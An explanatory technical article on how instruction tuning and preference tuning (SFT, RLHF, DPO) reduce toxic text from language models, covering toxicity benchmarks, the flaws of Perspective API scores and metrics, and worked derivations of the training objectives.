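# Instruction Tuning and Preference Tuning as Ways to Reduce Toxic Output from Language Models

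## Toxic output and the two stages of tuning

A language model is a program that computes how probable each token (a word or word fragment) is to come next in a stretch of text. It writes by picking one token after another. Developers train these models on very large collections of text, much of it from the web, and the models learn grammar, facts and style from it, along with insults, threats and slurs. Developers then train the model further to make it fit for use, usually in two stages. Instruction tuning trains the model on instructions paired with good responses. Preference tuning uses judgements that one response is better than another, or that a single response is good or bad. Both stages serve many purposes besides reducing toxic output.

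The usual definition of toxicity comes from the moderation of online comments. Perspective API, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores the toxicity of a text between 0 and 1, and defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) and *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) adopted that definition. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) used a classifier with a narrower definition, abusive speech against group characteristics such as ethnic origin, religion or sexual orientation. Swearing at a referee is toxic by the first definition but probably not by the second. In practice, the classifier a study uses determines what counts as toxic in that study.

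### Why web text leads to toxic output

Pretraining, the first and by far the largest part of a model's training, rewards the model for giving a high probability to the token that came next in the training text. This reward does not depend on whether the text is courteous or abusive, so if a sentence ends in a slur, training raises the probability of the slur in that position.

Training data contains enough toxic text to matter. Gehman and colleagues scored the web documents used to train GPT-2 and found that 4.3% were toxic, even though OpenAI had already excluded a list of offensive Reddit communities. An open replica of the collection was 2.1% toxic. These rates are roughly the same as the rates of abuse online in general.

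The same researchers set up the problem in the way most later work studies it. They scored sentences from the open replica with Perspective API and drew 25,000 from each of four equal bands of toxicity, so that the sample would include enough of the rare toxic sentences. They then split each sentence in two and used the first half, about twelve tokens long on average, as a prompt. This produced 100,000 prompts, about 22,000 of which are themselves toxic. A model under test completes each prompt, and Perspective API scores the completion.

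Gehman and colleagues sampled 25 continuations for each prompt from five models of the time. GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 88% of toxic prompts and 48% of harmless ones. The much larger GPT-3 did so for 50% of harmless prompts. Because one toxic continuation in 25 is enough to count, these figures do not mean that half of what the models wrote was toxic. Even when given only the marker for the beginning of a text instead of a prompt, all five models could be expected to produce text with a toxicity score above 0.5 within 100 attempts.

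Harmless prompts can lead to toxic output partly because of how the researchers built the dataset. Half of the original sentences scored 0.5 or more for toxicity, but only about 22% of their first halves did, so at least a third of the harmless prompts come from sentences whose writers went on to say something toxic. A model that predicts web text well will sometimes do the same. Wording also matters. For 1,225 prompts, all five models produced at least one continuation that scored 0.9 or more. Many of those prompts were toxic themselves, but the innocuous ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or to break off inside a stock expression such as "full of", which web text often completes with an expletive.

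Two experiments support the view that toxic training text causes toxic output. Gehman and colleagues continued GPT-2's pretraining on toxic documents only, and separately on non-toxic documents only. Before this extra training, the model had a 33% chance of producing at least one toxic text in 25 unprompted attempts. The toxic documents raised the figure to 93%, and the non-toxic ones lowered it to 9%. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) describes a similar experiment in which the pretraining data included varying amounts of text from the forum 4chan, up to a fifth of the total. Without countermeasures, more 4chan text made the output more toxic.

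The prompt also strongly affects how toxic a model's output is. One of the five models, CTRL, accepts a control code that sets the kind of text it should write. With the code set to Wikipedia, CTRL was clearly less toxic than the others when it wrote without a prompt, but it still produced a toxic continuation for 44% of the harmless prompts from the dataset, close to the rate for the other models. In the human-written sentences that Gehman and colleagues collected, a toxic first half made a toxic second half very slightly less likely, because writers usually confine the abuse to one part of the sentence. By contrast, *GLaM* (2021) reports that the toxicity of a large Google model's continuations closely followed that of the prompt. A base model, which has only been pretrained, can therefore produce toxic output both by reproducing patterns from its training text and by continuing in the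 tone of its prompt.

Gehman and colleagues tested models by giving them half a text, sampling several continuations and scoring them. This procedure has stayed in use longer than the models they devised it for. Hawkins and colleagues drew 2,000 of their 2,400 test prompts from Gehman and colleagues' 2020 dataset. Jain and colleagues rebuilt the dataset for 17 languages with much longer prompts, and researchers were still using the original in 2025.

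### The usual sequence of training

The best-known account of how developers turn a base model into an assistant is OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI started from GPT-3 and produced a family of models called InstructGPT. Developers have since varied the method, but researchers who study toxicity still use its parts as reference points.

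Tuning starts with a pretrained model, which has learned to continue documents, a different skill from doing what a user asks. When Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 an instruction in French to write a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, it replied with more instructions of the same type, such as to write a story about a child or a young man. This reply is useless as an answer, but it is a reasonable continuation, since a web page that contains one writing exercise may well contain several.

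For instruction tuning, the OpenAI team hired about 40 contractors and had them write demonstrations of good responses. The dataset held about 13,000 prompts, some from the contractors and the rest from customers who had tried earlier versions of the model. This stage, called supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to give high probability to each successive token, as in pretraining, but the text is now a response that somebody chose as an example. The resulting model treats its input as a task and answers it in the manner of the demonstrations. The training data contain no examples of toxic output to avoid, and the model imitates whatever the chosen responses contain, including any rudeness in them.

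Preference tuning uses comparisons between responses. The contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. Ouyang and colleagues used rankings on about 33,000 prompts to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response a contractor would prefer. The assistant then generated responses to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (proximal policy optimization, or PPO) made high-scoring responses more probable. A penalty discouraged the assistant from drifting far from its state after instruction tuning. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or RLAIF, for AI feedback, when another model supplies the judgements. The reward now applies to a complete response that the model itself has generated, and the model learns to favour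 the kind of response the raters liked.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, needs neither the reward model nor fresh responses. It uses existing pairs of texts to train the model to favour the preferred text in each pair, measured against a frozen copy of the model from before the training. Some researchers use pairs that concern only toxicity. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) pairs original toxic sentences with cleaned-up rewrites, which serve as the preferred texts. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, used 24,576 prompts, each with one toxic and one non-toxic continuation. They applied DPO directly to models such as BLOOM that had not been instruction-tuned, which shows that the order of the two stages is a convention.

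Preference tuning therefore pushes a model towards whatever raters prefer, which in a commercial assistant is mostly usefulness. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to prioritise helpfulness to the user when comparing responses for training, even if a request was potentially harmful, and to prioritise harmlessness and truthfulness only in the final evaluation.

Papers use the term "instruction tuning" differently. Jain and colleagues sort models into base, instruct and preference models by the last kind of training each received. Hawkins and colleagues use "instruction-tuning" for everything a developer does to a base model before release, including preference tuning. A reader who compares the two papers without noticing this difference may attribute the effects of both stages to one.

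### Continuing a toxic text and answering a harmful request

Toxicity researchers mostly study how a model continues a text when nobody has asked it for anything. A typical prompt is a fragment of a forum post or news article that breaks off mid-sentence, and the researchers examine what the model writes next. Much of the public discussion of AI safety instead concerns requests, in which a user asks for cyberattack code or instructions to build a weapon and the model either complies or refuses.

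A model can do well at one of the two tasks and badly at the other. Instructions for a weapon may be polite and get a low score from a toxicity classifier, while a stream of insults is toxic but gives no one a dangerous capability. Li and colleagues therefore distinguish lower toxicity in open-ended text from safeguards against malicious instructions. Jain and colleagues likewise treat toxicity and safety as related but distinct aspects of a model.

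A model that refuses harmful requests may still continue a toxic text. If developers teach a model to refuse with examples in which a user asks for something harmful, a half-finished hateful sentence does not resemble those examples, and the model may simply finish it. Hawkins and colleagues found tentative evidence that refusing requests and continuing toxic text are at least partly independent. They tested some models that hobbyists had altered to refuse less often. One altered Llama model was more toxic than its parent, while an altered Gemma model was hardly more toxic than its own. The evidence is tentative because the hobbyists documented their training data poorly.

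The tasks do overlap when a user explicitly asks for abuse, such as an insulting poem about a religious group. Training the model to obey then conflicts with keeping its output clean. Ouyang and colleagues let their models comply in such cases, reasoning that whether an output does harm depends on how it is used. Hateful sentences that do damage in a customer chatbot may be useful for training a hate-speech detector. Early in the project, they had asked contractors to mark outputs as potentially harmful, but they stopped because this required too much guessing about later use. They instead asked about observable features, such as whether a text denigrates a protected group. Toxicity, as classifiers define it, is one such feature.

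### What tuning reduces, and whether the method matters

A recurring question in research on tuning and toxicity is what exactly tuning reduces. It could lower the average toxicity of everything a model writes, or the chance of one very bad output among many. The reduction could hold only in English or also in other languages. Tuning could remove a model's ability to write toxic text, or only make the model less likely to use that ability, in which case later training might make toxic output more likely again.

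The second question is whether the method of tuning matters. Published findings seem to conflict. Jain and colleagues found no considerable difference in toxicity between models given different kinds of preference tuning on the same data. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) found that toxicity rose slightly after supervised fine-tuning and fell after PPO or DPO, though these changes were not significant. The results are hard to reconcile largely because these papers use "method" in at least four senses.

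It may refer to the stage of tuning. The comparison is then between a model after instruction tuning and a model after preference tuning.

It may refer to the loss function, the formula that turns data into changes in the model. Jain and colleagues meant this when they compared PPO and DPO with two other preference-tuning algorithms, KTO and IPO.

A third meaning is whether the training includes examples of text the model should avoid. According to *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026), DPO raises the probability of safe responses and lowers that of unsafe ones, while ordinary supervised fine-tuning has no such pairs to work with. The idea of using bad examples is older than DPO, since Gehman and colleagues suggested in 2020 that handpicked toxic documents might serve as negative examples when a model generates text. Bad examples also do not have to come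 in pairs. KTO accepts single responses labeled "good" or "bad".

Lastly, "method" may mean the feedback, that is, who or what judges the responses and by which standard. Human contractors and AI models may disagree about what is offensive. A model trained on pairs of toxic and non-toxic responses learns something different from one trained on pairs of more and less helpful answers, even if the loss function is identical.

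A single experiment can easily change several factors at once. Comparing supervised fine-tuning on good responses with DPO on pairs of good and bad ones changes the tuning stage, the loss function, and whether the model is trained on bad responses. If the DPO model's output is less toxic, any of the three may be responsible. Comparing DPO with IPO on identical pairs changes only the loss function. Since both models are trained on the bad responses, finding no difference between them doesn't rule out a large effect from those responses.

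## How toxicity is measured, and where the measures mislead

A language model's measured toxicity depends on the prompts, the number and length of the completions, the classifier that scores them, and the formula that combines thousands of scores into one number. Researchers have made each choice differently, and some choices can change a result as much as tuning does.

### The prompt sets

Later researchers built prompt sets to cover what the 100,000 English half-sentences of Gehman and colleagues leave out.

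Hateful text about a minority often contains no swear words or slurs. To build ToxiGen, a 2022 dataset, researchers had a language model write adversarial statements about minority groups while a classifier steered its word choice. *TriEval* (Srikantha, Singh and colleagues, 2026) drew on this design for its test prompts because ToxiGen concentrates on subtle content that simple filters miss.

RTP-LX (2024) extends the English dataset to other languages, with about 1,000 prompts in each. Human translators adapted most of the prompts to the local culture, and others are handwritten. Translation by hand is expensive, and Jain and colleagues argue that translated prompts may not reflect how people are rude in a given language.

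They therefore looked for toxic text that people had written in each language. They searched over 100 million web documents and followed the procedure of Gehman and colleagues, but split whole documents in half instead of sentences. The resulting dataset has 25,000 prompts in each of 17 languages, 425,000 in all, averaging about 400 tokens. Toxic documents were scarce because the makers of the main multilingual corpus had already removed pages containing words from a blocklist. In nine languages, fewer than one document in 10,000 was toxic. To make up the shortfall, they used machine translation for about 70,000 prompts, a sixth of the total. The toxicity scores of originals and translations correlated at 0.725, so translation made some prompts noticeably milder or harsher.

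The multilingual models that Jain and colleagues tested wrote more toxic text after these prompts than after those in RTP-LX, probably because the RTP-LX prompts are shorter. They also wrote more toxic text after these prompts than after translated messages from real chatbot users. A model can therefore look safer just because its developers tested it on shorter or more ordinary prompts.

### From many scores to one number

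Suppose researchers sample K completions for each of N prompts. Let t(p, i) be the toxicity score of completion i of prompt p. Most studies report at least one of three figures.

Expected maximum toxicity (EMT) takes the worst completion of each prompt and averages over the prompts:

EMT = (1/N) · Σₚ maxᵢ t(p, i)

Toxicity probability (TP) is the share of prompts for which at least one completion scores 0.5 or more:

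TP = (1/N) · (number of prompts with maxᵢ t(p, i) ≥ 0.5)

Average toxicity (AT) is the mean over everything the model wrote:

AT = (1/(N·K)) · Σₚ Σᵢ t(p, i)

If four completions of a prompt score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the prompt contributes 0.7 to expected maximum toxicity (EMT), counts as toxic when calculating toxicity probability, and contributes 0.275 to average toxicity.

Toxicity probability depends heavily on K, the number of completions. If each completion is toxic with probability q, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one toxic completion among K is 1 − (1 − q)^K. The table gives this chance for the values of K used in three well-known evaluations: 5 in HELM, a Stanford benchmark that compares many models; 10 in the work of Jain and colleagues; and 25 in the work of Gehman and colleagues.

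| Chance that one completion is toxic | 5 completions | 10 completions | 25 completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| 2.5% | 11.9% | 22.4% | 46.9% |
| 10% | 41.0% | 65.1% | 92.8% |
| 20% | 67.2% | 89.3% | 99.6% |

A model that writes something toxic once in forty attempts therefore has a toxicity probability of 47% in a study with 25 completions and 22% in a study with 10. A reader who compared the two figures might conclude that a treatment had halved the model's toxicity, when only the number of completions had changed.

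The measure also responds unevenly to real improvement. Tuning that halves the rate of toxic completions from 20% to 10% lowers the chance of at least one toxic completion in 25 only from 99.6% to 92.8%, whereas a fall in the rate from 2.5% to 0.16% lowers that chance from 46.9% to 3.9%.

Independence is a simplification, since some prompts provoke toxic text far more than others. GPT-2's 48% on harmless prompts could mean an average rate as low as 1.9% per completion, if each affected prompt led to exactly one toxic completion out of 25, or a much higher rate if a few prompts led to many. EMT rises with K as well, because the highest of 25 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first ten. Average toxicity doesn't grow with K, but it can hide a rare, very abusive completion among many bland ones.

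Measured toxicity also depends on the length of the completions. Gehman and colleagues sampled 20 tokens per completion, and Jain and colleagues sampled up to 512. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text minus every document with a toxicity score above 0.05. With 20-token completions, filtering lowered the toxicity probability on harmless prompts from 44% to 17%. When they allowed up to 100 tokens and deleted any unfinished sentence at the end, the same two models scored 37% and 4%, which makes filtering look much more effective. One reason to prefer the second procedure is that a hard stop after 20 tokens can cut a word in half and leave a fragment that looks like a swear word, which may set off the classifier.

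### Low scores from bad completions

A completion can get a low toxicity score because it is very short or incoherent. Three words leave little room for an insult, and repeated or garbled text may contain nothing that a classifier would flag. Such scores don't show that the model would avoid toxic language in a full, coherent continuation.

Jain and colleagues suspected such an effect in bloomz-560m, a small multilingual model with the lowest average toxicity of the six they compared. Its completions were poor and averaged 96 characters, against 524 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo. In languages with plentiful training data, bloomz-560m had an average toxicity of 0.142 and GPT-3.5-Turbo 0.197. On toxicity probability, the ranking reversed, with bloomz-560m slightly worse at 27.2% against 26.4%.

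A related problem is that tuned models trained only in English sometimes respond in the wrong language. If a model answers a Hindi prompt in English, the score no longer measures how toxic the model is in Hindi. The score may also be too low if the classifier handles the language of the answer badly.

A study that reports only toxicity scores can't rule out that tuning has made the model's text worse rather than cleaner. Researchers can guard against this by checking the quality of the text as well as its toxicity. Welbl and colleagues asked human raters whether completions were grammatical, comprehensible and consistent with the prompt. After removing degenerate samples from one method that tends to produce them, they found that their detoxified models stayed within about four percentage points of the original on each question.

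### What a Perspective score means

Jigsaw trained Perspective API on online comments that people had labelled for toxicity. Welbl and colleagues explain its score as the classifier's confidence that a text is toxic, so a mild but unmistakable insult can score higher than a vicious remark in unusual words. Users often misread the score as a measure of severity and assume that a text scoring 0.9 is much nastier than one scoring 0.6.

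Researchers disagree about whether the score can also be used as a probability. Welbl and colleagues call it calibrated, meaning that about 70% of texts that score 0.7 should be toxic. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, a review of 241 papers that use or study the service, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) call it uncalibrated, because Jigsaw normalised the scores on a collection that was half toxic and half harmless. The two descriptions can be reconciled, because a score can be right for a half-toxic collection and badly wrong where toxic text is rare. In the balanced collection, a score of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1 that a text is toxic. If only 1% of a model's completions are toxic, and the classifier otherwise behaves the same, Bayes' rule lowers the odds to 3 in 99, or a probability of about 3%. The same high score is therefore weaker evidence of toxicity when tuning has made toxic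 completions rarer.

The classifier also scores each text in isolation. In an example from the instructions that Welbl and colleagues gave their raters, the continuation "in nice houses" is toxic after the words "Poor people don't deserve to live", while "in squalor" is not. Neither phrase is offensive by itself, so researchers who score only the completion, as most do, will miss the difference.

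According to Hartmann and colleagues, the service also scored only the first 501 characters of its input, a limit absent from its published documentation. English text has roughly four characters per token, so a 512-token completion could turn abusive after the first quarter without affecting its score. The toxicity labels on Jain and colleagues' 400-token prompts would likewise describe only the prompts' opening lines.

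### Minorities, dialects and German

Perspective overrates the toxicity of text that merely mentions certain groups. In Jigsaw's own early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. This is probably because words for minorities appear more often in abusive comments than in ordinary ones, so a classifier learns to treat the words themselves as signs of toxicity.

Welbl and colleagues found the same pattern in text from language models. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of their unfiltered model's output, but in 4.1% of the output that scored above 0.5 for toxicity. For the model trained on strictly filtered text, the word appeared in 30.2% of the output above that threshold. One of the researchers read 50 of these flagged continuations containing the word and judged about a third toxic, a third harmless and a third unclear.

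Dialect has a similar effect. Tweets in African-American English had an average score of 0.36, against 0.26 for tweets in a variety associated with white Americans. When Welbl and colleagues used such tweets as prompts, the unfiltered model had a toxicity probability of 72% with the African-American English tweets and 59% with the others. Human raters saw almost no difference between the two sets of continuations.

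These errors can pass into a model if its developers use the same classifier to choose training data. After Welbl and colleagues filtered their training text with Perspective, the model became worse at predicting all kinds of text, but the decline was largest for African-American English and for text about marginalised groups. An evaluation with Perspective won't reveal this damage, since the classifier would have flagged the missing text as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues call this arrangement circular. In another method, Welbl and colleagues used a different classifier to discard toxic completions after the model had written them, which avoided part of the problem.

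The scores also differ between languages. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023), in *Toxic Bias*, machine-translated 10,000 German tweets about Covid vaccines into English and scored both versions. The German version typically scored 0.085 higher. For Italian tweets, the difference was close to zero. To test whether machine translation was softening the insults, the researchers translated Italian tweets into both German and English, and again the German versions scored higher. Even summaries of Wikipedia articles scored higher in German.

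The gap widens at higher scores, where it matters most. At a threshold of 0.7, a moderator would remove about ten times as many German tweets as English translations of them. Nogara and colleagues also noticed that a handful of exact scores kept recurring in German, which suggests a fault in the classifier. Jain and colleagues mention that Perspective uses a separate network for German and Portuguese. This could be connected, but outsiders cannot check.

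Some toxic text also scores too low. Hartmann and colleagues cite an abusive Hindi word that scored 0.10 while its English equivalent scored 0.97. They also find that the service systematically misses implicit hate speech, which readers need background knowledge to recognise. A model tested in several languages may therefore seem more toxic in German and less toxic in Hindi than it is. Comparing a model before and after tuning in one language is safer, provided that tuning doesn't change the kind of text the classifier gets wrong.

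### What human raters found

Welbl and colleagues tested whether a lower toxicity score means less toxic text. They applied three methods to their DeepMind model, separately and in combination: filtering the training data, discarding toxic completions, and steering the model's internal state away from toxicity as it generates text. The same question applies to instruction tuning and preference tuning, which they did not test. For each variant, at least three people rated each of 300 continuations. High-scoring continuations had become so rare that the team deliberately oversampled them.

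The overall result supports the use of automatic scores, because ranking the variants by average Perspective score gave largely the same order as ranking them by the raters' average toxicity ratings.

The agreement broke down among continuations that scored above 0.75, where the raters found far fewer toxic ones than the scores implied. The discrepancy grew with the strength of the detoxification. After strong detoxification, most of the continuations that the classifier marked as probably toxic were false alarms, as expected when toxic text is rare. However, the samples were small, with only three continuations left in the top band when the researchers combined all three methods. The raters also agreed with one another only moderately (0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), partly because the instructions left open how to treat sarcasm, quotation or rudeness towards Nazis.

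The finding means that a large drop in toxicity scores after tuning is good evidence that a model's text has become less toxic. A small difference between two models that both score very low is only weak evidence that one is less toxic, because the lower-scoring model may just mention minorities less often.

### Retraining, closure and replacements

Jigsaw has repeatedly retrained Perspective without announcing every change. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect by rescoring old texts. The number of prompts in Gehman and colleagues' dataset that counted as toxic fell from 21,744 in 2020 to 11,676 in February 2023, a drop of 46% (the paper's text gives 49%). The dataset was designed to have 25,000 full sentences in the top quarter of the toxicity scale, but after rescoring, about 5,200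 scored in that range.

Rescoring also changed comparisons between models. HELM had tested 37 models at different times and kept the original scores. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored completions, 24 models changed rank on the share of toxic completions, and one OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd. Rescoring the same completions from UDDIA, a detoxification method, lowered its EMT from the published 33.2% to 23.6%.

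A researcher who compares a newly tuned model's toxicity score with a baseline score from an older paper may credit the tuning with a drop caused by a change in the classifier. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring all the texts in a comparison at the same time, and publishing the completions so that others can do so.

This remedy will soon be unavailable. Jigsaw will close Perspective after December 31, 2026, and won't directly support users in moving to another tool (*Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*). Nobody outside Jigsaw will then be able to score a new model on the old scale or reproduce a published score, though researchers will still be able to regenerate completions from openly available models and judge them by other means. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers can measure how far a new classifier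 agrees with Perspective on those texts, but the archive can't supply scores for anything written later.

Llama Guard, a language model trained to detect safety risks in prompts and responses, is one candidate to succeed Perspective. Jain and colleagues ran it on the English completions of all their models and found a correlation of 0.78 with Perspective. That is high enough for the two to agree on most broad comparisons, but about 40% of the variation in one score remains unexplained by the other. When the researchers read the texts on which the two differed most, they found that Perspective was better at catching explicit abuse, hate speech and derogatory language, while Llama Guard picked up subtly unsafe text and risks other than toxicity. Replacing Perspective with Llama Guard would therefore change what a study measures, and the version of Llama Guard they tested supports only English.

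Other replacements have their own drawbacks. Detoxify, the most widely used open classifier, covers seven languages and was trained on data released by Jigsaw, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI offers a free moderation service, but can change the model behind it, as Jigsaw could. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier combines a fixed version with a clearly stated and tested definition. They advise researchers to use human labels where possible, and otherwise calibrated classifiers that anyone can download.

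Some researchers instead use a general-purpose language model as a judge. Srikantha and colleagues rejected Perspective because its scores can change between versions, and had Anthropic's Claude Haiku rate each response against a written rubric. Such a judge can take context into account, and users can define toxicity in the prompt. But Claude Haiku runs on a company's servers, so its users depend on Anthropic much as Perspective's users depended on Jigsaw. It was also one of the four models tested, and the only closed one. Srikantha and colleagues report clear differences in toxicity between the closed model and the three open ones, but without a second judge, readers can't tell how much of this is due to how Claude Haiku rates its own answers.

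## What the training objectives predict

Each kind of tuning minimises a loss, a number that falls as the model fits its training data better. The formulas for these losses show how toxic a model should be after tuning if training works perfectly. In these formulas, x is a prompt, y is a complete response, and π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x. The reference model, π_ref, is the model at the start of preference tuning.

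### The losses

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) minimises

L_SFT = −E[ log π(y|x) ]

where E is the average over the chosen examples. The loss falls when the model gives the chosen texts a higher probability, and it contains nothing else.

Preference tuning starts from comparisons, and it needs a rule that links comparisons to scores. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the gap in reward determines how often raters choose one response over another:

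p(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When two responses have equal rewards, raters split evenly between them. They choose the higher-reward response 73% of the time when the gap in reward is 1, and about 95% of the time when it is 3. These rates depend only on the gap, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change them.

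To train a reward model, developers minimise the following loss, in which y_w is the response that won a comparison and y_l the one that lost:

L_R = −E[ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) ]

RLHF then tunes the language model to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

The responses y now come from the model itself. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has moved from the reference model. It is the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over the model's own responses, and it is zero only if the two models are identical. The constant β sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence, so the lower β is, the further the model can move from the reference model to increase the reward.

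### Why RLHF and DPO share an optimum

For a single prompt, the RLHF objective is a sum over all possible responses:

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) · [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

The reward r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), so it can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y) · log( π(y) / [ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ] )

The expression in square brackets is the reference model's probability, scaled up for responses with a high reward. These scaled values do not add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing them by their sum, Z, gives a proper distribution:

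π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

In terms of π*, the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

Z does not depend on the model being trained, and the divergence can't be negative. The RLHF objective is therefore highest when the divergence is zero, which means the tuned model equals π*.

The result is older than DPO, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used it in reverse. If a tuned model is optimal for some reward, the formula for π* gives that reward:

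r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Z is impractical to compute, because it is a sum over every possible response. But it is the same for both responses in a comparison, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model takes the difference. Putting the remaining terms into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

L_DPO = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) ]

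DPO therefore fits a reward model whose score is β times the log of the probability ratio between the tuned model and the reference model. If this fit recovers the true reward gaps, the tuned model is π*, the same model that RLHF reaches using a separate reward model.

The equivalence depends on several assumptions. Both methods must learn from the same preferences, and those preferences must follow the Bradley-Terry model. The comparisons must determine the reward of every response the model could give, and the reference model must give each of those responses some probability. Training must find the exact optimum, and the network must be flexible enough to represent it.

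### A worked example

Suppose the reference model's output is toxic 20% of the time on some prompt, and the reward is 1 for clean text and 0 for toxic text. The formula for π* multiplies the probability of clean text by e^(1/β), leaves the probability of toxic text unchanged, and then divides both by Z.

With β = 0.5, clean text has a weight of 0.8 · e² = 5.91 and toxic text has a weight of 0.2, so the tuned model produces toxic text 3.3% of the time (0.2 / (5.91 + 0.2)). With β = 0.1, the weight of clean text rises to 0.8 · e¹⁰, or about 17,600, and the rate of toxic text falls to about 0.001%.

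When β = 0.5, toxicity does not fall to zero because removing the last few per cent would increase the drift penalty by more than it would increase the reward. The reference model scores 0.800 on the objective. A model that never writes toxic text gets the full reward of 1 minus a drift penalty of 0.112, for a total of 0.888. The model that is toxic 3.3% of the time scores higher, at 0.905.

The reward gap in this example corresponds to raters choosing the clean text in 73% of comparisons. The next table shows how toxicity changes from a starting rate of 20% if they choose it more or less often.

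| Share of comparisons won by the clean text | Toxicity after tuning, β = 0.5 | Toxicity after tuning, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 27.2% | 65.0% |
| 50% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 55% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| 73% | 3.3% | 0.001% |
| 95% | 0.07% | practically 0 |

A low β amplifies whatever raters prefer, including toxic text if they find it slightly more useful or amusing. The reward and β determine the result regardless of the algorithm, so PPO and DPO should both arrive at 3.3% if they reach the optimum.

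How often the tuned model is toxic also still depends on the prompt. Tuning divides the odds of toxic text by the same factor on every prompt, about 7.4 for β = 0.5 and a reward gap of 1. On a hostile prompt to which the reference model gives a toxic response 90% of the time, the tuned model would still give one 55% of the time. Since no finite reward can bring a probability down to zero, the tuned model could still produce every toxic text that the reference model could, only less often. In the first example, a set of 25 independent completions would still include at least one toxic completion 56% of the time.

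### Responses that the preference pairs leave out

Preference pairs cover a tiny part of what a language model can write. Suppose the reference model's output is 80% clean, 15% swearing and 5% veiled contempt, and in every pair the preferred text is clean and the rejected one contains swearing. The DPO loss then depends only on the ratio of clean text to swearing in the tuned model's output. For a given ratio, the loss is the same whether veiled contempt makes up 1% or 60% of that output.

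*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) proves this weakness formally. Any model that maximises the RLHF objective for a reward fitted to the pairs also minimises the DPO loss, but some models that minimise the DPO loss do not maximise that objective. The paper's counterexample has three responses. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never gives the third, and the only training pair prefers the first to the second. If a and b are the tuned model's probabilities for the first and second responses, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β). This is lowest when b is zero, so a model that gives the first response 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time minimises the loss. RLHF can't arrive at this model, because its optimum, π*, gives zero probability to any response that the reference model never gives.

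Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, object that this construction allows the implied reward to be arbitrarily wrong and assumes that raters never disagree, a pattern that no finite reward can produce. They removed both assumptions and found that DPO can still fail. Even if its implied reward is accurate on average for the reference model's responses, the tuned model can drift without limit towards a response that the reference model never gives. They call the claim that DPO and RLHF are equivalent "folklore" because it requires the implied reward to be right for every response, which training on a sample can't guarantee.

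Both proofs use a response with zero probability under the reference model. Real language models give every string a nonzero probability, so the failure can't occur in quite this form. The practical risk remains, since a response with a probability of one in a billion will not appear in any preference dataset.

### Sampling during training

PPO is less exposed to this problem because it generates new responses throughout training. If veiled contempt becomes more common, it appears in those samples, and the drift penalty on them grows. DPO trains on a fixed dataset, so it does not sample what the model has begun to write. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes DPO's penalty as implicit, meaning that it holds at the optimal solution but does not restrain the model before it reaches that solution.

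Xu and colleagues illustrated the difference in a simulation with eight prompts and eight possible responses. DPO raised the probability of one response that was missing from the preference pairs from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model for PPO had similar errors, but the drift penalty largely kept PPO from exploiting them. Song and colleagues formalize this protection by showing that if the reward always lies between −R and R, the drift of the RLHF optimum can't exceed 2R/β. Developers can enforce such a limit by clipping the reward, whereas DPO's implied reward has no natural limit.

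The KL penalty limits drift from the reference model but does not itself reduce toxicity. If the reward model gives veiled contempt the same score as clean text, PPO's objective favours keeping the ratio between the two as it was in the reference model. Sampling during training therefore helps remove a kind of toxicity only if the reward model scores it lower than clean text.

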